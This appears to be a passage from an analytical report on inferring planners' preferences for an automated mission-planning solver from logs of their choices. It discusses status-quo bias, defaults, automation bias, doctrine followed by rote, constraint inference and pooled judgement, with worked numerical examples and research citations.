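Planners may also defer to the solver because they think it calculates better than they do. Deference and attachment to the current plan lead to the same choice when the solver recommends no change. When it recommends a new plan, a deferential planner will accept it and an attached one will resist it. If planners favour a suggestion merely because it is already on the screen, they should favour it just as much when it comes from a colleague.

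### What keeping plan C implies

Suppose the current plan is C, the slow and safe plan in the three-plan example, and the planner keeps it. If the model has no penalty for changing plans, this choice implies that *w* is at least 20/3. But if the model adds a penalty to every plan except the current one, the intended weight of 2 also fits the choice. At that weight, C scores 14 minutes worse than B, so a penalty of 14 minutes or more makes C the best choice.

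Nobody can tell from the log which account is right, or whether the penalty reflects a real drawback of changing the plan or only the planners' attachment to it. The choice between these explanations matters once the situation changes. The table gives the solver's plan under a weight of 7 with no penalty, a weight of 2 with a penalty of 20 minutes, and a weight of 2 with no penalty.

| Situation | w = 7, no penalty | w = 2, penalty of 20 | w = 2, no penalty |
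|---|---|---|---|
| C is the current plan | C | C | B |
| C is current and its expected loss rises to 3% | B | C | B |
| A is the current plan | C | A | B |
| There is no current plan | C | B | B |

The first two solvers choose the same plan only in the situation that produced the log. If a new threat raises the expected loss of C to 3%, the solver with the high weight abandons C, while the solver with the penalty keeps it. If the current plan is A, the first solver switches to the safest plan and the second keeps A. On a fresh mission, the solver with the high weight adds 20 minutes to reduce the expected loss by three percentage points, a tradeoff the planner never intended. The last column shows what the planner would want if the attachment to C served no purpose.

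A log in which different plans were current is more informative. No single weight explains keeping both A and C. Without a penalty, the fit returns 5/3 if the planners kept A and C equally often and 20/3 if they kept C more than twice as often as A, so the estimate depends on which plans they happened to inherit. With a penalty of 14 minutes, every choice in the log is optimal at the intended weight, but also at any other weight from 2 to 4, so the log still doesn't determine the weight. An analyst who preferred the smallest penalty that fits would choose 10 minutes and a weight of 10/3.

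### Comparing newcomers with people who already have a plan

Economists have studied this problem most closely in health insurance, where employees can choose again every year but seldom do. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that only 3% to 4% of Harvard employees changed plans in a typical year. To see whether the rest were content, they compared them with new employees, who had no plan to keep. Among people aged 42 to 51, 43.1% of long-standing employees had the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 22.7% of new employees. Long-standing employees were also more likely to have it in every other age group.

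Some of that gap may reflect a real drawback of switching, because leaving Blue Cross for a health maintenance organisation could mean leaving a familiar doctor. When Harvard introduced a cheaper Blue Cross option that kept the free choice of doctor, 466 people moved to it from the standard version in the first year, about 5% of all those enrolled. Some people who had stayed with the standard version were therefore willing to switch when they could keep their doctor.

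*Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2013) studies a more abrupt change, a large firm's overhaul of its insurance. Handel's account for the London School of Economics, *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), compares two groups of about 1,500 employees each, with almost identical demographics. One group joined in the year the premium for comprehensive insurance rose, and had to choose at the new prices. The other had joined a year earlier, and many of its members would keep comprehensive insurance by default. The newcomers were much less likely to choose comprehensive insurance.

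Handel then fitted a model with separate terms for health risk, risk aversion and inertia, and estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year. Comparing new and existing employees helps to separate these terms, because both groups' choices depend on what they think of the options, but existing employees' choices also depend on the plan they already have. Paperwork, the effort of comparing options and habit could all keep people in their existing plans, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between these causes.

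Without a term for such obstacles, a model could wrongly infer that an employee who kept expensive cover greatly fears risk. Handel and Kolstad (2013), in *Health Insurance for Humans*, note that economists typically infer attitudes to risk from insurance choices in this way, ignoring poor information and the perceived hassle of some plans. When they evaluated a hypothetical change to the menu of plans, leaving these obstacles out of the model more than doubled the estimated harm from exposing people to risk. Inferring a weight of 20/3 from a choice to keep plan C is the same kind of error.

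A planning cell could similarly compare missions that planners started from scratch with missions they inherited from an earlier shift. If planners usually choose B when starting from scratch but keep C when they inherit it, the fresh choices are better evidence about *w*, and the inherited ones then help to estimate the penalty. But the missions have to be comparable. If planners start from scratch mainly in emergencies, the emergencies could explain the different choices.

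### People who choose against the default

Often there is no group without a default. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, developed a method for cases in which everyone has a default but the defaults differ. They applied it to a firm that changed its pension scheme's default in April 1998. Employees hired before the change had to sign up to join, while those hired afterwards were enrolled unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1% under the first rule and 85.9% under the second.

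Anyone who signed up under the first rule acted against the default. If the default only ever draws people towards itself, these employees would also have been in the scheme under the second rule. By the same reasoning, the 14.1% who opted out under the second rule would have stayed out under the first. The two groups of new hires were alike, so Goldin and Reck could add the percentages. About 63.2% of employees would make the same choice under either rule, and the share of them who prefer to enrol is

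$$\frac{0.491}{0.491 + (1-0.859)} \approx 0.777$$

The method needs only one choice from each person, and nobody has to know which individuals are the consistent ones. It rests on four assumptions:

- The default does not alter which outcome a person prefers.
- Which default a person faces is unrelated to how that person would choose.
- People who would choose the same option under either default do prefer it.
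- The default never pushes anyone away from itself.

The remaining 36.8% of employees followed whichever default they had, so their choices show nothing about what they prefer. The share of all employees who prefer enrolment could therefore be from 49.1% to 85.9%. Goldin and Reck narrowed this range with further assumptions. If those who followed the default have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, the share is 75.0%. If people follow the default because little is at stake for them, it is 69.2%.

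Suppose planners choose between B and C on many similar missions. When C is the current plan, they switch to B 30% of the time, and when B is current, they keep it 90% of the time. By the same formula, 40% of planners are consistent, and three-quarters of those prefer B. Preferring B to C means that *w* is at most 20/3, so the result gives only an upper limit on the weight.

The assumptions are harder to meet in planning than in pensions. The method can account for the effort a planner spends changing a plan. But if retasking vehicles in flight causes missed handovers, switching to B is worse than having started with B, so the current plan affects what the planner should prefer. The second assumption fails if C is the current plan because an earlier planner knew that this mission was unusually dangerous. The third fails if planners share a bias unrelated to the default, such as ignoring expected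 losses when busy.

### When stability is part of the intent

If two plans score within a minute of each other and the forecast moves by two minutes with every update, a solver with no penalty for change may keep switching between them. Each switch looks like an improvement, but the crews and units that rely on the plan never get a settled one. A commander who wants to keep a plan unless there is a good reason to change it is making a genuine trade-off, and a solver that ignored it would misrepresent the commander's intent.

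Handel's study also gives a reason not to treat all inertia as waste. Policies that reduced inertia helped individuals choose better but substantially worsened adverse selection, in which people who expect high medical bills gather in the most generous plan and drive up its price. Adverse selection has no direct counterpart in mission planning, but it shows that changes that suit each person separately can harm the group.

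When changing a plan causes real disruption, the designers can add an explicit penalty, which should depend on what the change disrupts. For example, a penalty of five minutes per retasked vehicle would add 20 minutes to a plan that retasks four vehicles and five to a plan that retasks one. The penalty could be zero until someone else has seen the plan, then rise as the start time approaches.

These details also help to tell from the log whether planners kept a plan because changing it would be disruptive or because they were attached to it. If they change plans freely the evening before and rarely in the last ten minutes, they are probably responding to real disruption. If they are just as reluctant when no vehicle has moved and no other unit knows the plan, attachment is the better explanation. The test is imperfect because attachment can also grow with time. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe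 how people stay with a course of action to justify what they have already put into it.

### Approvals that become training data

When a solver suggests plans and learns from the planner's responses, its suggestions become part of the evidence about what planners want. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes this general pattern as a feedback loop, in which decisions change the data used to retrain the model. The loop does not arise if new cases enter the training data regardless of the decision.

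Suppose two planning cells both have an intended weight of 2. The first cell's solver starts with a weight of 7 and suggests C on 100 identical missions. The second starts with 1.5 and suggests A on the same missions. In both cells, the planners approve 90 suggestions and replace ten with B. Retraining gives a weight of 20/3 on the first log and 5/3 on the second. Each weight fits its log with zero loss, but neither is the intended weight, because the ten corrections moved each estimate only to the point where B ties with the original suggestion.

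Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, warn that software that learns from its users can mistake their habits and biases for what they want. If people save more when deductions come automatically out of future pay rises than when they reduce present income, an algorithm trained on their choices in the first setting would infer that they like saving, while one trained in the second would infer that they don't.

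*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people reject fewer suggestions when rejecting one takes more effort. In the study, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports, and half of them had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. That half rejected fewer figures and let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A planner who rejects a plan usually has to produce another, which is far more work than correcting a figure.

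Participants caught 82% of the errors that resembled misspellings, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A plan based on the wrong weights is more like the second kind of error, since every figure on the screen can be correct. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference.

The military evidence is thinner and somewhat more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. But the cadets were volunteers answering a survey of about 12 minutes, and identifying a target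 is simpler than choosing between mission plans. Kahn and colleagues describe behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as limited. They cite an earlier review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Approvals may therefore become less informative as a solver improves.

People can also have reasons to approve a suggestion they doubt. Clinicians interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with an AI recommendation, especially if the patient's record preserved it. A planner whose log will be used in an inquiry could have the same worry, and the approval would then be weak evidence of how the planner views the trade-off.

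An override is usually better evidence of what a planner prefers than an approval. Goldin and Reck's reasoning suggests that someone who acts against the default probably prefers the alternative, whereas an approval may come from someone who would have approved anything. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using clinicians' overrides this way, to train a model that ranks later recommendations. But it also treats a low override rate, shared by clinicians of high and low capability, as a sign that the recommendations are well calibrated. The rate would also be low if both groups had stopped checking. To tell good calibration from a lack of checking, a planning cell needs some plans that its planners drew up before they saw the solver's suggestion, and a log that identifies those plans.

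## Following doctrine by rote

A planner may also choose a plan because a standing rule excludes the others. Many of these rules come from doctrine, the armed forces' published guidance on how to conduct operations. NATO defines doctrine as authoritative but requiring judgement in its application, and US joint publications have long allowed commanders to depart from their guidance in exceptional circumstances. Commanders also state their intent, the purpose of an operation and the result they want, so that subordinates can adapt when the plan no longer fits the situation.

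Rules of engagement, which limit when and how forces may use weapons, are binding, so a planner who thinks one is wrong for a particular case has to ask permission to depart from it. A standard distance between aircraft is more often a default, which the planner can change for a good reason. Planners can follow either kind of rule by rote, applying it without asking whether it serves its purpose in that case. This does no harm while the rule serves its purpose, but the log of their choices looks the same when it no longer does.

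### When the model leaves out the rule

In the three-plan example, suppose a standing rule forbids expected losses above 2%. C is then the only permitted plan, so the planner has to choose it even though B is better at the intended weight of 2.

If the analyst includes the rule in the model as a constraint, C is the only feasible plan, so it is the best one at every weight, including zero. Even a thousand such missions would provide no information about *w*. If the analyst leaves the rule out, the model treats A and B as plans the planner rejected, and again gives a *w* of at least 20/3.

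The solver will use that weight even where the rule never applied. Suppose the rule protects a small fleet of expensive aircraft, and rescue teams with cheap quadcopters are exempt. In one rescue, plan G takes 30 minutes with an expected loss of 5%, and plan H takes 55 minutes with an expected loss of 1%. At the intended weight, G scores 40 and H scores 57. At the learned weight of 20/3, G scores 63.3 and H scores 61.7, so the solver picks H. Survivors wait another 25 minutes to avoid 4 percentage points of expected loss, which the planner would have accepted to save eight minutes.

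Leaving a rule out of the model can also make people seem to care less about something than they do. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two options, worth 0 and 2, and a person who chooses somewhat randomly but favours the better one. They would take the better option 88% of the time, but a rule caps this at 75%. A fit that ignores the cap estimates the difference in value at about 1.10 instead of 2, and would still predict 75% if the cap were lifted. A fit that includes the cap is correct but less precise, because any difference of 1.10 or more matches the person's choices.

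They also prove that, for choosers of this kind, a constraint has exactly the same effect on behaviour as some change to the rewards. An analyst who leaves out the rule may therefore still predict every choice correctly, as long as the rule and the conditions stay the same.

### When the solver can trade the rule away

Where the rule does apply, the learned weight is too weak to enforce it. At a weight of 7, C beats B by 77 to 78. If a closed air corridor reopens and shortens B by two minutes, B wins, and the solver breaks the 2% rule to save 22 minutes. A higher weight only increases the time saving needed to break the rule. At a weight of 100, the solver would still choose B over C if that saved more than five hours.

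Converting rules of engagement into penalties could be disastrous. If the designers replace a ban on strikes near a hospital with a penalty, the solver will plan a strike there whenever the target's value outweighs the penalty. The designers may not notice this from the log of past choices, since the penalty may outweigh the value of every target in it.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how a small change can make a learned penalty fail. An expert avoids a route worth 2 because it passes through an unsafe place, and takes a safe route worth 1 instead. A penalty of 1.1 on the unsafe place explains this choice, because it reduces the first route's value to 0.9. In a new environment, the unsafe route is worth 2.1 and the safe one 0.9. The penalty reduces the unsafe route's value only to 1.0, so the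 software takes it, whereas a learned prohibition on the unsafe place would still have ruled it out.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in four simulated grids, where they trained penalties and prohibitions with a reward of 1 at the goal and then raised the reward to between 2 and 15. Only the penalties led to unsafe routes. However, prohibitions took more data to learn. The theoretical bound on the number of samples is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. This factor is 100 when γ is 0.9.

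The guarantee of safety covers only absolute prohibitions, such as a no-fly zone. It does not cover a 2% limit on expected losses, because a plan can include a dangerous stretch if the rest is safe enough. For limits like this, Yue and colleagues' method learns how much each action in each place counts toward the limit, and new conditions can change how those amounts add up. They still find the method more reliable than a penalty, because a change in the rewards cannot offset the limit. If the limit is already written down, the designers can avoid the problem by entering the 2% directly.

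### Learning limits as well as weights

Not every rule is in writing, so some researchers try to infer constraints from choices. Most work on inverse optimization learns only the objective, because learning the constraints makes the fitting problem much harder. Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, do the reverse, assuming that the objective is known and linear. They start from a simple shape *Z*, such as a triangle, and learn how to stretch, turn and move it to obtain the set of permitted plans in each situation *s*:

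$$X(s) = \{A(s)z + b(s) : z \in Z\}$$

The fit chooses *A* and *b* to minimize two kinds of error. One occurs when the observed plan lies outside the learned region, and the other when a plan inside the region scores better than the observed one. Both are zero exactly when the observed plan is the best one the region permits.

Ren and colleagues tested this on a simulated power network with three plants, using 100 decisions for training and 200 for testing. In the best setting, their method's predicted outputs differed from the true ones by 1.50 on average, compared with 2.58 for a method that learned only a quadratic cost. The simplest version of their method did worse than both, with an error of at least 3.20.

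In a second experiment, the method was used to infer which of ten possible transmission lines existed. It found a network that fit the data with zero loss, but that network had four lines and the real one had five. A wrong set of constraints can therefore fit the data perfectly, just as a wrong weight can.

The same thing happens with the 2% rule. If the analyst knows that *w* is 2, the choice of C shows that something excluded both A and B, since both score better. But any limit on expected losses from 1% to just under 4% would exclude them, and so would a ban on missions shorter than an hour. If *w* is unknown too, a weight of 7 with no limit could also explain the choice. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that inferring rewards and constraints together can greatly increase the ambiguity.

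To tell a limit from a strong preference, the analyst needs choices in which the two would lead to different plans:

| Options | Limit of 2%, w = 2 | No limit, w = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | C | C |
| 30 minutes with 3% loss, or 60 minutes with 1% | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 50 minutes with 1.8% loss, or 53 minutes with 1% | 50 minutes | 53 minutes |
| A, B and C on a mission exempt from the rule | B | C |

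No single weight explains the choices in both the second and third rows. Giving up 30 minutes to avoid two percentage points of loss implies a weight of at least 15 minutes per point, while refusing to give up three minutes to avoid 0.8 points implies a weight of at most 3.75. A limit on loss between 1.8% and 3% would explain both choices.

When a rule is a default, the exceptions show roughly how much the planner thinks following it is worth. Suppose the planner keeps C when B takes 50 minutes but chooses B when it takes 30. At the intended weight, B is better by 14 minutes in the first case and by 34 in the second, so the planner values following the rule at between 14 and 34 minutes.

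Variety matters in robotics too. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) assume that if an expert avoided an action that would have earned more, it was probably forbidden. With only one task, methods of this kind tend to forbid everything the expert didn't do, so Kim, Swamy and colleagues combine tasks that have different known rewards but share a constraint. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making toast or washing up.

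They also work out that identifying a constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action, and that the constraint must have left the expert worse off in each of them. Even a small grid with 100 positions and four moves would need 400 policies. They consider exact recovery unrealistic for practical problems and aim instead for behaviour that performs at least as well as the expert's and is nearly as safe. That is a sensible aim for a robot, but a planning cell that achieved it would still not know which rule its planners were following.

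*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) addresses the harder problem of inferring the task's reward and the constraint together. It splits what it learns into a task-specific part and a task-independent part, and treats the second as the constraint. However, a habit that planners repeat on every kind of mission would also be learned as part of the constraint.

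The same goes for any method that finds a cutoff. For example, no order or manual requires the busy planner's 12% cutoff for expected losses, but a constraint learner could find it and a designer could then enforce it as policy. The designer should first find out who set the limit and whether that person had the authority to set it.

### Rule-following as an adjustable trait

Another approach treats respect for rules as a trait of the decision-maker. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Medical Triage Alignment dataset, a set of 62 written scenarios about who should get treatment first. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the work. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios to test six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "protocol focus", and labelled the possible answers as high or low on the attribute being tested.

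Protocol focus is the tendency to set priorities by a rule instead of considering reasons for an exception. A person with high protocol focus follows the rules even when that seems to waste time or effort. Hu and colleagues adjusted a language model's protocol focus by describing the desired level in its instructions. The high version tells the model to follow rules strictly, even when the context seems to call for an exception. The low version allows exceptions when a rule seems not to have been meant for the situation or seems to lead to a worse outcome.

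This worked fairly well across the six attributes. Without such instructions, Llama 2 13B, a small open model of the time, gave the desired answer about half the time. With them, and with a vote over repeated answers, it did so 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones. Protocol focus was among the easiest attributes to adjust, but only three of the 62 scenarios test it, and Hu and colleagues caution that results from so few may be less reliable. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) later reported 83.3% on protocol focus for three of the four general-purpose models they instructed in this way, which is five right answers out of six across three scenarios and two target levels.

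Treating protocol focus as a separate attribute helps when a planner avoids losses because of a rule, since the model can attribute the choice to protocol focus and leave the weight on losses unchanged. But the dataset only shows that software can follow an instruction about protocol focus. Inferring the trait from a log is harder, because a planner who checks whether each rule still makes sense will usually find that it does, and will then choose the same plans as one who never checks.

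A single setting for protocol focus is also too coarse. A commander may want strict obedience to the rules of engagement but flexibility about the spacing of aircraft, and no one level gives both. The low setting also fails to distinguish making an exception because a rule was not meant for the case, which is the judgement doctrine calls for, from breaking a rule because the result looks better, which may be misconduct. Recording how binding each rule is would be more useful than scoring each planner's obedience.

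### Stored lessons and frozen conditions

There is a good argument for copying doctrine even when planners cannot explain it. Suppose a rule prevents an accident that would otherwise happen once in 500 missions. A planner who ignored the rule for 100 missions would have an 82% chance of never seeing the accident, and might reasonably conclude that the rule was useless. An organisation that has flown tens of thousands of missions has enough experience to know that the rule is useful. Learning from one planner's results, or from a short log, could discard the rules that matter most.

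The argument against following doctrine by rote is that a rule reflects the conditions in which it was written. If every planner follows it, the log contains no missions planned without it, so nobody can learn from the log that the rule has stopped helping.

Operation Linebacker II, the American bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972, illustrates both arguments. The B-52 bombers belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), and another article in Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that their tactics and training were geared to nuclear war. SAC's headquarters planned the first raids and required every bomber to turn sharply after releasing its bombs. Robert Harder, who flew 145 combat missions in B-52s, writes for HistoryNet that this turn was a nuclear procedure, meant only to help the aircraft survive the blast of its own weapon. SAC had carried it over into earlier conventional bombing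 in Vietnam, where it was pointless but harmless because those missions met little resistance.

A general at one of the bomber bases later called the turn over Hanoi "the murder point". The turn weakened the bombers' jamming of enemy radar and changed a tailwind of more than 120 knots into a headwind, which cut their ground speed by nearly 250 knots within range of anti-aircraft missiles. SAC lost three of 129 bombers on the first day, none of 93 on the second and six of 99 on the third. By Harder's account, missiles hit five of those nine during or just after the turn.

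The quiet second day encouraged SAC to use the same tactics on the third. The average loss rate would not have revealed a problem either. Teixeira (1990), in *Linebacker II*, a study for the Air War College, reports that it was 2.8% over the three days, close to the 3% headquarters had predicted. SAC then dropped the turn and varied the routes and altitudes. On the eighth day it lost two bombers out of 120, but it had also improved its jamming and stopped sending its most vulnerable model over Hanoi, so dropping the turn was only part of the reason for the low losses.

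Accounts differ on why SAC required the turn. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Linebacker II*, it was meant to get the bombers out of missile range as soon as possible. If so, the planners had a current reason for the turn and misjudged its effect, which is a different mistake from following a rule by rote. Explanations for the rest of the plan also vary. When a navigator asked why all the bombers used the same routes and altitudes, the briefers told him it was for ease of planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine also mentions a tight deadline, and reports that SAC's commander had rejected an earlier plan with attacks from several directions mainly because he feared civilian casualties. An analyst with only the flight plans could not have told whether they reflected habit, haste or concern for civilians.

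SAC's planners kept a rule that no longer served its purpose, and they also discarded others that were still useful. Teixeira notes that the plan prohibited a manoeuvre against missile-tracking radar that had been standard in the earlier bombing. The planners also ignored a lesson that fighter crews had learned over North Vietnam a few months before, to avoid predictable tactics.

A solver needs the reason for each rule as well as the rule. The designers can enter a binding rule as a constraint and record beside it what it is for, when it applies and who can change it. The software can then enforce the rule and alert the planner to any mission outside those conditions. If Harder is right about the turn, an entry reading "protects the aircraft from its own nuclear weapon" would have raised an alert on the first conventional mission in 1965, when SAC could have dropped the turn without losing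 anything.

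## Individual quirks and pooled records

Some habits belong to one person. A planner who once lost an aircraft to a flat battery may always keep a large reserve afterwards, while a colleague with the same orders keeps barely enough. An organisation that learns weights from many planners might hope that these quirks cancel out, making the pooled record more reliable than any one planner. This hope predates inverse optimization, and researchers have tested versions of it on factory managers, clinicians and bankers.

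### Managers who are erratic but sound on average

Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, studied how managers schedule production and employment. He thought experienced managers give roughly the right weight to sales, stock and other factors, but do so inconsistently because moods and irrelevant cues distort single decisions. He proposed fitting a rule to a manager's past decisions and using it to make the next ones. For example, an analyst could regress each month's production on the sales forecast and the stock in hand, then use the fitted coefficients to set future production. Bowman illustrated this with half a dozen cases, including ice cream, candy and paint plants around Boston.

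Bowman's coefficients describe how much a manager produces in a given situation. They are not weights in an objective function, because they don't measure what the manager values. Inverse optimization infers what the manager values from the decisions, so it needs a stronger assumption about those decisions.

In a doctoral thesis on the theory, Remus (1974), in *Utilization of an Executive Decision Game to Test Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory*, worked out when inconsistency does more harm than bias. Suppose costs rise with the square of the distance from the best decision. If a manager's decisions have a standard deviation of σ, and their average is Δ away from the best decision, the expected cost above the minimum is

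$$c(\sigma^2 + \Delta^2)$$

where *c* sets how steeply costs rise. Inconsistency therefore costs more than bias only if the bias is smaller than one standard deviation. A rule that always follows the manager's average removes the σ² and keeps the Δ².

Suppose the best battery reserve for a type of mission is 20%, and *c* is 1. A planner who averages 23% with a standard deviation of 8 points has an excess cost of 64 + 9 = 73, while a rule that always sets 23% has an excess cost of 9. Another planner averages 30% with a standard deviation of 3 points, for an excess cost of 9 + 100 = 109, while a rule that always sets 30% has an excess cost of 100. Both rules outperform their planners, even though the second keeps its planner's 10-point bias.

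The rule's advantage also depends on the variation in managers' decisions being error. Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, proposed criteria the theory must satisfy and applied them to production planning at an electronics firm. A rule based on managers' average behaviour considerably outperformed their first plans, which they made with little information about future sales. When they revised those plans with reliable information about particular items, they clearly outperformed the rule. Remus adds that the theory is meant for experienced managers making recurrent decisions, and that the rule must include the variables they use. If a mission planner holds back two aircraft because a pilot has just radioed that fog is coming in, a rule with no weather variable would average out that good judgement as if it were inconsistency.

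Remus tested the theory on 107 students in an introductory business course at Michigan State University. Each ran a simulated firm for eight quarters, competing with about eight others for sales. Nobody knows the optimal strategy for this game, so Remus fitted rules to the students who finished first and measured everyone against those rules. Students who finished lower were more erratic, as Bowman would expect, but they were also more biased, and the evidence for the two effects was equally strong. On his fitted line for production volume, the typical distance from the winners' rule rises from about 60,000 units for first place to 126,000 for ninth, compared with an average output of 535,000.

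The benchmark favours the winners because it was fitted to their own decisions. Simpler rules with two or three variables showed the pattern for production volume but not for price or marketing. The students were also beginners, whereas Bowman wrote about experienced managers. But Remus cites two earlier analyses of production-scheduling games that also attributed poor results to both bias and inconsistency. An organisation should not assume that its planners are right on average, especially when many of them are new.

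### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Psychologists found much the same thing in studies of expert judgement. They give a judge, such as a doctor or a loan officer, a set of cases described by the same few cues, and fit an equation that predicts the judge's answers. Then they use the equation in place of the judge, a method called judgmental bootstrapping. They fit the equation without using the actual outcomes of the cases, yet its answers are often more accurate than the judge's.

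Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, analyse this with the lens model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_s R_e + C\sqrt{1-R_s^2}\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$$

Here *r_a* is the correlation between the judgements and the truth, and *R_e* is how well the best linear combination of cues predicts the truth. *R_s* is how consistently the judge follows a linear rule of their own, and *G* is how closely that rule's answers match those of the best linear combination. *C* measures whether the judge's departures from their rule are useful. Replacing the judge with the model gives an accuracy of *G* times *R_e*, which restores the accuracy lost to inconsistency but removes whatever *C* contributed.

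For example, let *G* be 0.8, *R_e* 0.7 and *R_s* 0.8. If the judge's departures are pure noise, the judge's accuracy is 0.45 and the model's is 0.56. If *C* is 0.3, because the judge notices things that the cues leave out, the judge's accuracy rises to 0.58, above the model's. This is the lens model's version of Kunreuther's result. If the departures are noise but *G* is only 0.4, because the judge weighs the cues badly, the judge's accuracy is 0.22 and the model's is 0.28. The model is still more accurate than the judge, even though it uses the judge's bad weights.

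In a talk on this research, Kaufmann (2016) reported that the model did better in 42 of 52 tasks, and that this held for both novices and experts. The gains were usually small. When 43 bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies, the model raised the correlation with the truth by 0.03. The gain was 0.17 for 98 psychology students who forecast first-year graduate grades. The model did worse than ten clinicians who estimated IQ from inkblot tests and than 16 insurance managers who predicted which sales staff would succeed.

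In all these tasks, researchers could check both the judge and the model against an outside criterion, such as a bankruptcy or a test score. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that models had a larger advantage when this criterion was objective. A plan log contains no such criterion for the weights on planning objectives. It may record how long each mission took and how many vehicles came back, but no outcome can show how many minutes a lost vehicle should be worth.

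### What averaging leaves in

Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone makes. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 people in the United States to predict monthly high temperatures in cities around the world. Models fitted to people's estimates were more accurate than the estimates, and they helped most with cities in the Southern Hemisphere, the hardest group to predict. But Hardy and colleagues suspected some participants did not know the seasons are reversed there. If everyone in a group thought July was hot in Sydney, a model of their estimates would repeat that mistake.

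The point can be made more exact by supposing, unrealistically, that each plan gives a direct reading of its planner's weight. Planner *i*'s reading on mission *j* is then

$$w_{ij} = w + b + q_i + e_{ij}$$

where *w* is the intended weight, *b* a bias that all the planners share, *q* a personal quirk and *e* the error on that occasion. Averaging over *n* planners with *m* missions each gives an estimate centred on *w* + *b*, with a variance of

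$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}$$

if the quirks and errors are independent and average zero. More missions from the same planners reduce only the second term. Take an intended weight of 2, a shared bias of −0.4, quirks with a standard deviation of 0.6 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. Four planners with 100 missions each give an estimate with a standard error of 0.30, and with 1,000 missions each it is still 0.30. Having 36 planners with 100 missions each brings it down to 0.10. All three estimates are centred on 1.6, so bringing in more planners only narrows the estimate around the wrong number.

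Many of the habits described so far would fall under *b*, because planners in one cell use the same software with the same list order, follow the same standing rules, and get busy at the same times. Their individual quirks may not cancel out either, especially if one planner wrote most of the log. Quirks also don't fade quickly with experience. Remus cites research by Norman in which each team playing a business game developed its own pattern of decisions and kept a recognisable style, such as extreme caution or gambling. When events partly contradicted a team's picture of the game, the team usually adjusted the picture instead of abandoning it.

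### Two planners and one pooled weight

Real plans give only ranges for the weight, and pooling them can cause problems that averaging numbers does not. Suppose one planner chooses A, the fast plan in the three-plan example, and another chooses C, the safe one, on an identical mission. A requires a weight of at most 5/3 and C requires one of at least 20/3. No weight fits both choices, so the analyst looks for the weight with the smallest total suboptimality loss.

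| Weight *w* | Loss from choosing A | Loss from choosing C | Total, weight on minutes fixed at 1 | Total, weights summing to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/3 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 16 | 5.3 |
| 20/3 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 3.9 |

With the weight on minutes fixed at 1, the total is lowest at *w* = 5/3, and the planners appear to care little about losses. Many solvers, including the disaster-response solver of Shakeel and colleagues, require the weights to sum to 1. To meet that requirement, the analyst divides both weights by 1 + *w*, which also divides the total by 1 + *w*. The total is then lowest at *w* = 20/3, which gives weights of 0.13 on minutes and 0.87 on each percentage point of expected loss. The same two choices now make the planners look four times as concerned about losses.

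The two conventions give different weights because they measure disagreement in different units. At a weight of 5/3, the choice of C is 15 minutes worse than the best plan, which is equivalent to 9 percentage points of expected loss. At 20/3, the choice of A is 30 minutes worse, equivalent to 4.5 points. An analyst who counts in minutes will therefore prefer 5/3, while one who counts in percentage points will prefer 20/3. Making the weights sum to 1 mixes the two units, so the result depends on how the software records them. The same convention gives 5/3 if durations are recorded in hours instead of minutes.

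Fixing the overall size of the weights is harmless when some set of weights fits every choice, because a loss of zero is still zero after rescaling. It is no longer harmless when planners disagree, because every loss is then positive and the analyst has to compare them. Any study that pools several planners' records, like the one at Dow, therefore has to choose a scale.

The scale can affect which option the solver picks. Between the earlier options D and E, a solver with a weight of 5/3 picks the riskier D, and a solver with a weight of 20/3 picks E. In the rescue with cheap quadcopters, the 5/3 solver picks the 30-minute plan and the 20/3 solver picks the 55-minute plan. If the commander's intended weight is 2, each solver gets one of these missions wrong.

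Averaging the planners' own weights would give yet another answer. If those weights were 1 and 8, the average would be 4.5, and the solver would choose B, which neither planner picked. B is also best at the intended weight of 2, but only by luck. If the weights were 1 and 16, the average would be 8.5, and the solver would choose C.

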